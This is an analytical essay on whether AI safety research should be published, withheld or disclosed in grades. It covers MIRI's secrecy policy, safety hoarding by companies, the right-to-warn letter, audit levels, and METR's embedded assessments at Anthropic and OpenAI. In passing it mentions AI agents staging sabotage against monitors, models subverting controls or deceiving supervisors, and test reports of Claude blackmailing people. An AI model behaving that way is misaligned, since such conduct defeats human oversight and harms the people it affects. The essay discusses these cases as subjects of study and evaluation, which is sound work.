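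But such clarity might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Soares illustrated this with two mathematical ideas. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is something between 2 and 3. It shows a programmer how large an error could be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to developing the machine learning systems that can. A discovery of that sort might lead to new and dangerous capabilities.

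Researchers cannot easily tell in advance which sort they have found. Soares thought it was very hard to know what ideas an insight might lead to five or ten years later, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays. A delay would let MIRI decide later whether to publish a result, develop it further or share it only with groups it trusted. He accepted that a delay would also give other people less time to build on the result, and that they might waste effort rediscovering it.

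The size of the danger also depends on how AI develops. Soares reasoned that if existing deep learning methods were already close to AGI, new theory would have little time to influence capabilities work. The case for secrecy is therefore weaker if AGI is near. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how near it was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI arrived soon.

The argument so far supports checking results before publishing them, which MIRI could have done without making secrecy the default. MIRI made it the default because expecting to publish affected how its researchers thought. Someone who plans to publish has to ask whether each new idea could be dangerous, and answering takes considerable work. Soares and others at MIRI reported that they flinched away from ideas they had not yet checked. Soares feared that these ideas might include most of the deep insights they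 were looking for, and wrote that researchers should not have "walls within their own heads".

Under MIRI's policy of secrecy by default, researchers can tell their colleagues about an idea immediately, and MIRI has to assess its danger only if it wants to publish it. A team might have a hundred ideas in a year, five of which turn out to be worth publishing. If its members assumed that everything would be public, they would have to consider the dangers of all one hundred before discussing them freely. Under MIRI's policy they would have to assess only those five, which they would understand much better by then.

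MIRI had already tried this on a small scale, in closed retreats and research rooms. The participants shared an understanding that their ideas would not leave the room, except perhaps after a lengthy approval process and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further and wider.

That observation rests entirely on what the researchers said about themselves. Soares does not give the number of sessions or participants, compare the ideas with those from open sessions, or cite an independent assessment of them. He also says closed rooms freed people from worrying about how their research would look to others, so the relief may have come from having no audience rather than from having no hazards to consider. People who feel freer may also have more ideas without having better ones. Still, only the researchers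 could report which ideas they had avoided, so their reports are reasonable evidence that the flinching happened, but poor evidence that closed rooms improved the research.

If everyone must support a release, each person has a veto, and the model behind the unilateralist's curse shows how much useful work this can hold back. Suppose a result would do good if released (V = +1), and ten people judge it with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each person favours release about 84% of the time, but all ten favour it only about 18% of the time. A group that follows this rule strictly will therefore withhold most such results, even though nearly all its members usually want to publish.

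Soares had other reasons for the policy, unrelated to danger. He thought most AI researchers would lose little by waiting for a clearer version of MIRI's ideas, just as most scientists had lost little by waiting for James Clerk Maxwell's version of Michael Faraday's work. Faraday, a physicist, had filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes and diagrams, and Maxwell later expressed their content in three lines. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time away from research, and Soares often found that people who had read MIRI's papers had badly misunderstood the purpose of the work.

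These reasons justify a delay only until the ideas are clear enough to explain. The hazard argument gets stronger at that point, because an idea that is easy to explain is also easier for someone else to use. By Thrasymachus's division of labour, a private draft should be published once it becomes a polished, convincing paper, but hazard control may then require more caution than ever.

Like MIRI, OpenAI expected to publish less. Axios noted that OpenAI's charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's decision was useful, at least because it would produce data on the consequences.

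### What supporters concede

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with new people, so it would find recruits harder to attract and to judge. Donors would see less of the work they funded, visitors and distant scholars would have less to comment on, and keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction. Outside researchers would also lose insights that might have sped up their work, though he was not very worried about that. He hoped to make up for some of the lost recruitment, and MIRI was already running workshops and a summer fellowship with 30 places, but he thought it would probably suffer most of the other drawbacks in full. He singled out the damage to collaboration with the few outsiders working on the same confusions, calling it "a real cost and not worth dismissing".

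Those drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, when it depended more on outreach and had less money. By 2018 Soares believed that attempts to influence people and build the field were a large majority of the research motivated by concern about AGI, so MIRI could leave outreach to others. A new group with no reputation would find it harder to ask donors to trust work they cannot see. Not every group could follow MIRI's example, because the policy relies on other organisations to keep explaining the subject in public.

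*Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* contains a similar worry from the funder's side. Karnofsky remembered his frustration as an outsider who could not find out how important institutions thought. Much of Open Philanthropy's audience came from effective altruism, the movement to do good as effectively as possible, and he saw too little mentorship there. He wondered how the next generation of well-informed critics would develop if all the serious conversations took place in private.

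Thrasymachus thought the biggest problem with private drafts was exclusion, because some people who could give or use good early feedback can't get into the networks that provide it. Thrasymachus suggested that insiders watch public forums for promising strangers. For example, if Alice sees Bob make good comments, she may send him her next draft. Raemon replied that people could do this but generally don't.

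## The case for publishing by default

Keeping a draft private excludes strangers who could have used or improved the work. The case for publishing by default starts with these people because authors have little reason to consider them when deciding whether to publish.

### Who pays and who benefits

In March 2023 the AI professor David Krueger published *Publish or perish*, a short post giving a stylised account of conversations with AI safety researchers outside universities. He had urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They answered that this took a lot of effort and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. They agreed with him that people they had never met might have valuable expertise, but said they didn't know how to write such papers and lacked the time and motivation to learn. Krueger concluded that the problem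 was incentives, and that funders might have to make their money conditional on work that outsiders can follow.

One commenter explained the incentive problem by calling publication a public good, since the author does the work and other people get most of the benefit. Suppose the researcher with the twelve-page memo would need 40 hours to turn it into a public paper. Publishing would save her 10 hours, because a stranger would correct a mistake early, and would save a hundred other people 2 hours each. Together they would save 210 hours, but her own share is less than the 40 hours she would spend, so she doesn't publish. If most authors do the same calculation, the field will publish too little even though nobody wants to keep anything secret.

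Another commenter was not convinced that nearly everyone errs in the same direction. This commenter argued that for some people and projects, aiming for a conference would cut the amount of research done by half or more, especially if it changed what they chose to study. In the example, the researcher might use those 40 hours to write a second memo. If that memo would save other people 300 hours, she should write it first, though it can save strangers that time only if they can read it.

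The same commenter observed that academics already have strong reasons to publish, since papers bring them grants, jobs and status. In response, they split one result into several papers, follow fashions and make their findings sound more original than they are. People can thus produce too much of a public good if they are rewarded for it. The two commenters may have had different people in mind. A university lecturer needs papers for promotion, but a researcher funded by grants from AI safety donors may gain little from them. Universities also gave such researchers little encouragement. Krueger told the news site Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

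Krueger also suggested, cynically by his own description, that not publishing protects a researcher's position, because newcomers have to ask for access and nobody with more skill can show that the work is wrong or obsolete. Commenters replied that anyone can read a forum post for free, and that boredom with academic formatting was a more likely reason for not publishing. Krueger said he was describing an effect, not accusing anyone of planning it. The effect should be stronger for a private memo, because a newcomer can't follow a link to it.

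Most of this debate compared forum posts with conference papers, so it was about how to publish rather than whether to. The objection about time is strongest against formal papers. Even experienced academics can struggle with them. The economics professor Jakub Growiec, for example, titled an essay *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*. Posting a memo online takes much less time, though its author still has to remove confidential information and add the caveats that outside readers need. The commenter who called publication a public good recommended starting with a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review. A preprint attracts less feedback than a journal submission but brings many of the same benefits.

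### Merton's norms

If publishing mostly benefits other people, it is surprising that scientists publish so much. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, attributed this to a shared moral code that includes a norm he called "communism", meaning common ownership. Later writers often call it communalism. Under this norm, which is the opposite of secrecy, findings belong to the whole community because scientists build on the work of past and present colleagues, and a discoverer can claim only recognition and esteem.

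Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, who did not tell other scientists about important discoveries. They admired his talent and perhaps his modesty, but felt he had failed in a duty. Merton observed that scientists condemn people for suppressing a discovery even when they have no ulterior motive. By that standard, someone who leaves a memo unpublished is at fault even if she was just too busy.

Organised scepticism, another of the norms, requires scientists to suspend judgement and test every belief by evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions treat as beyond question. This is hard to do with withheld findings. Merton also linked openness to honesty. He knew of no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually moral, and thought fraud was rare in science because other experts could check the results. He expected more abuse where experts deal mainly with laypeople.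 An official who receives a private briefing on AI is often in the layperson's position, with no rival expert present.

Merton inferred these norms from what scientists said, praised and resented, so his essay is evidence of what they valued in 1942, but it doesn't measure what openness achieves. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) reports that in more recent surveys over 90% of scientists recognised the norm of sharing, although fewer consistently followed it.

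Heesen argues that scientists would often share their work even without a norm of sharing, because credit goes to whoever publishes a result first. In his model, scientists compete to finish a project with several stages. Whoever completes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next one.

Take two equally fast scientists and a project with two equally difficult stages, each worth 1 point of credit. Anna finishes the first stage before her rival, who always publishes as soon as she can. If Anna publishes, she gets 1 point immediately and has an even chance of winning the second, for an average of 1.5. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival completes the first, in which case she gets both points. Otherwise her rival publishes the first stage, and Anna has only an even chance of winning the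 second. Her average is then

½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25,

so she does better by publishing.

Suppose the second stage is worth 9 points but is no harder than before. Anna then averages 5.5 points if she publishes the first stage and 7.25 if she keeps it secret. Heesen's result requires credit for each stage to be roughly in proportion to its difficulty, which isn't true in this case. Academic science may often meet that condition, but a company that earns most of its money from the finished product probably doesn't. Merton similarly thought the scientific norm was incompatible with treating technology as private property, and quoted an American court's ruling that an inventor may withhold a discovery from the public. Scientists may therefore keep publishing out of self-interest, but we shouldn't expect AI companies to do the same without some other pressure.

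### Safety hoarding

The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, which collected conflicting staff accounts of publishing at AI companies, introduced the term "safety hoarding" for a company's choice to delay important safety research for commercial reasons.

The essay's author proposes several such reasons. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe supplier. It may expect stricter laws and hope to comply sooner than its rivals, or it may hold a result until the public cares more about safety and will give the company more credit. Some safety techniques also improve the product. For instance, a reliable way to stop models from gaming their tasks would be worth money to any developer. A company that has found a good technique but considers it too expensive to use may also keep it private to avoid the embarrassment of being asked why it doesn't use it.

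These motives would lead to different behaviour. A company seeking a reputation for safety would advertise its result and keep the method secret, because customers cannot admire it for a technique they have never heard of. A company that had shelved an expensive technique would hide its existence. Outsiders have some chance of noticing the first kind of hoarding but almost none of noticing the second.

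A commenter on the essay argued that the reputational motive would lead companies to hoard mainly research that prevents everyday failures. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether the model makes costly mistakes, but it has little reason to pay extra to reduce any risk of human extinction, because that risk falls on everyone. The essay's author replied that the two problems are hard to separate, because a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks wastes a customer's money and may also be a sign of greater danger.

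The clearest evidence that companies withhold safety knowledge comes from self-driving cars. The essay describes an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, whose interviewees saw safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies a competitive edge, and one called the data "the new gold". Self-driving car companies have to demonstrate safety before they can put their cars on the road, so safety knowledge helps them reach the market. But developers of language models face no equivalent test, so their motive to withhold safety knowledge should be weaker for now and stronger if regulation tightens.

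The essay's author is confident that AI companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and calls parts of the essay speculative. Teams may use a result internally before they find time to write it up. Engineers may also make many small improvements to published methods and think none of them deserves a paper, even if together they matter a great deal. The staff accounts don't establish that anyone is hoarding safety research to gain an advantage.

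Most of the harm the essay predicts would occur whatever a company's motive for not publishing. One company may release a model without a protection that another has already invented. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may repeat the same work, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company is working on it. A developer with lower standards could end up with the most powerful AI without having learned its rivals' safety methods. The author also sees possible benefits from withholding research. A company that cannot copy its rivals' safety research has to hire its own safety team, which may understand the methods better and will use money that could have gone into more powerful models. The essay does not estimate the size of any of these predicted effects.

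Companies that do publish may suffer for it. Another commenter recalled hostile news stories about Anthropic after it reported that its model Claude had blackmailed people and contacted the authorities in tests, and thought it sad that the press had punished the only company to publish such research. Someone else blamed Anthropic's own marketing for the coverage. If the first commenter is right, voluntary openness puts the most candid company at a disadvantage. A common rule would help, because a company attracts less attention for an unwelcome finding when its rivals have to publish theirs too.

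### The right to warn

The public may also have a claim to information that would not help any researcher, because it has to live with the risks. Thirteen current and former AI company employees made this argument on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

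The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" says that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. It says companies had only weak obligations at the time to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees could fill part of the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

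The threat of retaliation was concrete. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. By the time the letter appeared, OpenAI had told most former staff that it would not hold them to such agreements.

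The signers asked companies to promise four things: no agreements that forbid criticism about risk, an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, a culture that permits open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. The promises would let an employee warn the public about a dangerous test result but would not oblige the company to publish it, so the letter does not call for publication by default.

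California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. It also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers within the company, even if nobody has broken the law. This partly addresses the signers' complaint about whistleblower protection, but it covers only some staff and does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

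Changes in company practice have done less for the public. Under an agreement made through the Frontier Model Forum, companies share information with their competitors. The full text is not public, and according to the essay on closed-door research, it is unclear how binding the agreement is. Judging by the published description, it does not appear to cover methods for dealing with the dangers companies report to each other.

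### Who has to justify secrecy

On this view, anyone who wants to withhold something should have to give the reason. The owner of a report can always explain what harm publication might do, but outsiders cannot argue for releasing a report they do not know exists.

A good reason for withholding information identifies a specific harm. The essay on closed-door research accepts several: a safety technique that would also make models more capable, the details of a successful attack on a model already in public use, and an early finding that could cause a false alarm, which a company might withhold briefly while it investigates. It also mentions, with less conviction, that future models may learn bad behaviour from research describing it. Trade secrets are another accepted reason, but a narrow one. William Saunders, who signed the open letter, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about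 Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that trade secrets are information a competitor could use to copy a system. He distinguished them from a company's other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give it no competitive advantage.

A company could not withhold research because it is embarrassing or because the problem it describes has no known solution. The company would have to publish a study finding that AI destroys jobs, for example, because the study would not give anyone a dangerous method or a copy of the product.

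Navaie sets out a procedure that puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a piece of safety research. They must complete a form with five parts: who could misuse the research and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether editing or limited access would reduce it, how much to release now, and when to reconsider. A committee that includes an independent reviewer and an outside expert decides, and any missing part of the form is a reason to refuse the restriction. The members sign a public log entry, which records the type of material withheld and the review date but not the content. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

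A log entry may attract attackers by revealing that a secret exists. The procedure also applies only when somebody decides to withhold a result. If a company has 65 unpublished safety projects and nobody found time to write up 50 of them, the committee would examine at most 15. For the other 50, the essay on closed-door research suggests that companies set up channels for quick, tentative research notes, which would make publishing easier.

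Navaie demands more of a claim the more important it is. Early conceptual work needs little more than clearly labelled conjectures, a list of uncertainties and a statement of conflicts of interest. A claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model has to meet the full standard. This partly answers Nate Soares's worry that MIRI's researchers would avoid ideas they had not yet checked for danger, because researchers don't have to publish their brainstorming.

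Navaie's procedure still conflicts with Soares's position when a result is finished but nobody can tell where it will lead. Soares treated that uncertainty as a reason to keep the result private. Under Navaie's procedure, a researcher who can't say who might misuse a result, or how, has no adequate case for restricting it, so it is published. The choice between the two rules depends largely on how often research of this kind turns out to be dangerous.

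## The case for graded disclosure, and its record so far

A researcher who can divide a result into parts has options between those two rules. Advocates of graded disclosure argue that the evidence for a safety claim is often separate from the details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Where it isn't, they would let trusted reviewers read the unpublished material and report whether the claim holds up. Navaie accepts this approach for material that passes his test for a restriction, and compares it with medicine. Drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish their trial plans and recorded side effects, and a doctor judging a drug's safety needs the trial results far more than the manufacturing methods.

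### Four levels of disclosure

Navaie sets out a "disclosure ladder" with four levels, L0 to L3. Suppose an AI company reports that its monitoring software catches 95% of attempts by the company's own AI agents to sabotage its code, because the software caught 380 of the 400 attempts the company staged.

| Level | What the company releases | Who can check the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, testing method and overall results | Anyone can repeat the test and judge whether the staged attempts were realistic |
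| L1: public with redactions | The same material without the details of the attacks, and a reason for removing them | Anyone can check the arithmetic and the design, but not how difficult the attacks were |
| L2: controlled access | The attacks as well, but only to vetted outsiders who accept conditions | The vetted outsiders can repeat the test, and everyone else relies on what they report |
| L3: delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why the company is holding it back, then the material itself once the danger has fallen | Nobody outside the company at first, and anyone later |

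At L1, a statistician could estimate from 380 catches in 400 attempts that the true catch rate is between about 92% and 97%, but only for attacks like those in the test. Suppose the software caught all 300 of the crude attacks but only 80 of the 100 that resembled what a capable model would try. A vetted tester at L2 would see that the catch rate for the more important group was only 80%. If she could publish that breakdown without describing the attacks, the public would learn the most important fact and a would-be saboteur would learn very little, but if her contract forbade it, only she and the company would be better informed.

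The company could also combine levels by publishing the overall figures now, giving the attacks to testers, and releasing the attacks to everyone once it has fixed the software.

Some results are harder to divide into a part to publish and a part to withhold, because the dangerous details are the evidence. A working attack on an encryption algorithm is the clearest proof that the algorithm is weak, but its discoverer could convince a sceptic without explaining the attack, by decoding a message the sceptic chose. A company that says it is improving its models faster than before has no similar way to prove it, because rivals might learn what to copy from the figures that would support the claim.

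Navaie intends the ladder to cover commercial secrets as well as dangerous ones, but anyone using his form to justify a restriction must state who could misuse the material and how much harm they would do. Those questions suit an attack on a model better than a trade secret. The procedure is also looser inside companies. Where the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company's safety team may replace the outside expert on the committee, although any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named outside reviewer.

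### Tearlines

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they need to warn people who aren't cleared to know their sources. They use a tearline, a part of an intelligence report that gives its substance without the sensitive sources and methods, so they can release it more widely. The name comes from the line across the page where an official could tear off the releasable part. Intelligence Community Directive 209, issued in 2012, governs how US agencies write tearlines.

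Suppose an intelligence agency's full report includes a customs clerk's tip that smugglers would move explosives through a port on Friday. The tearline might read only "Smugglers will probably move explosives through the port on Friday." The police chief can act on that, but can't tell whether it came from one clerk or a year of intercepted messages. The agency has released its conclusion and held back the evidence, whereas Navaie wants companies to release as much of the evidence as they safely can. An AI company that publishes the sentence "catastrophic risk is low" and redacts its reasons has written a tearline. That may be enough for someone who already trusts the company, but it is little use to a researcher who wants to check whether the sentence is true.

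In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended that intelligence agencies separate information from its sources when they first write a report, and begin with the version that can be shared most widely. Anyone who needed more could ask for it, and the system would record the request. Writing in layers from the start helps because the author then knows which sentences depend on a secret. A cautious official who has to redact a finished document may not know, and will tend to remove too much.

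### How far to trust an auditor

Readers who can't see the evidence need to know how closely the reviewers looked at it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed audits in which independent experts use non-public information to check leading AI companies' safety and security claims. They argued that publication alone can't create well-founded trust, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

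Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and also examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers near the state of the art and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

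In the sabotage example, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's list of 400 attempts. An AAL-2 auditor might also ask staff how they chose the attempts. Only an auditor at the highest level could be sure that the company hadn't staged 1,000 attempts and reported the 400 that made its software look best. All three might publish "we found no serious problem", which is informative only if the reader knows the audit's level.

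Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. Those conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, since a company can change its models within weeks. Several contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties well, but they would also benefit if audits became common.

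### METR's pilot with four companies

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried a version of this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while it works through a problem). The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

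METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

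Other terms favoured the companies. Any of them could withdraw without a public announcement until it approved the use of its non-public facts. They could also redact or anonymise those facts, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

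All of this is known because METR disclosed it. METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability" and explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

Silent exit could bias such a report even if every sentence in it were true. Suppose ten companies join a pilot and four have a serious weakness. Two of those four read their private reports and leave, and everyone else stays. The public report then covers eight companies, two of them weak, so readers see a rate of 25% when the true rate is 40%. If the organiser announced departures, readers would at least know that two companies were missing and could suspect that they had serious weaknesses. Companies would also have less reason to leave, because one with a middling result would rather stay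 than be grouped with companies that had something to hide.

The option to leave silently matters even if nobody uses it. An evaluator who knows that a harsh private report may make a participant withdraw, wasting months of work, has a reason to write a gentler one. But the companies may have joined only because they could leave, and the public could have learned less from a stricter pilot with two participants than it did from this one with four. All four named companies stayed to the end, so any bias in the account of them would have to come from the facts they declined to release, the claims METR left out, or caution on METR's part.

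The public report begins with a redaction statement, a reviewer's note on whether withheld material mattered to the conclusions. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is more credible than a company's own assurance, because METR had seen the redacted material and the companies didn't control the statement. But the statement covers only what mattered to METR's conclusions, and an economist or a regulator with a different question might need a fact that METR considered incidental.

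METR has sometimes also assessed the redactions. In its review of a 2025 pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR found that the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. When METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, its criteria included the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the reasons for them. A reader can learn more from such an assessment than from a bare statement that nothing important is missing.

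### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report in May, using non-public material from the company, and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion.

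Much of the problem was a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as negative. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before fully automating it.

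On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but it accepted that the risk was very low because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. Opus 4.6 had been out for months, so many people outside Anthropic could have noticed if it had. The lack of reports would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

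If the reviewer could have published only a verdict, the public would have learned that METR agreed with Anthropic but not that the company's reasoning was poor, which readers need to know when they read its next risk report. Readers of a summary also can't find a miscounted survey response, because someone made the error while turning the responses into the summary.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed after the company responded. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal Anthropic review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Private access therefore let METR ask follow-up questions as well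 as read unpublished material.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with employee-like access to an AI company, has an even closer view. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as its own staff do.

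EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions.

The loss of the veto was a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, came out five days after the announcement but under older terms, which let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but weaker evidence about reviews in general, since the public would never see one that a company had vetoed.

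METR soon published a finding that tested the new terms. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in R&D accounted for most of the acceleration. AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less time to notice and correct a problem.

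According to the redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

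METR's staff could therefore examine the company's internal data, while the public could read the conclusion, some of the evidence and a description of what was missing. A committee of the British House of Commons tried to see more, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. In her reply, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

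Navaie's L2 is meant for readers like this committee, who have a good reason to see sensitive material but shouldn't publish it. Anthropic may reasonably have doubted that politicians and their staff could keep a valuable secret. Its stated reason covers two different harms, since a rival that copied its methods would take its customers and might also build dangerous AI sooner. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the company gave to each, and under a voluntary system it doesn't have to tell them, because it decides who may read its own secrets.

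An earlier disagreement shows why access to the private version matters. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but a reader might have thought the figure was as low as 1.3.

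In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raised a more basic problem with relying on reviewers. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but research on losing control of AI has no settled methods, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra saw a valuable role for outside evaluators, but worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, and argued that a field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

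METR's assessment supports her. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. One honest reviewer would be enough if the evidence could be read only one way, but when experts can reasonably disagree, the public needs to hear from several of them. A verdict from the only group with access may also seem firmer than it is, especially because people tend to give secret information extra weight.

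### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get employee-level access to OpenAI too. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

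*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, starting in early December. The work covers OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the assessors' work, which removes one obvious reason for them to please the company.

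Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can state publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. If Transluce discovered that an internal model was deceiving its supervisors, the public could not read about it until the model was released. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question the company's executives, but it doesn't replace independent critics.

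Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo regards its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

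The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the team switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the assessor can't find the logs, she can't report it, but she may say that the company declined to confirm something and explain how that limits her conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of testimony that might be the only evidence of a problem.

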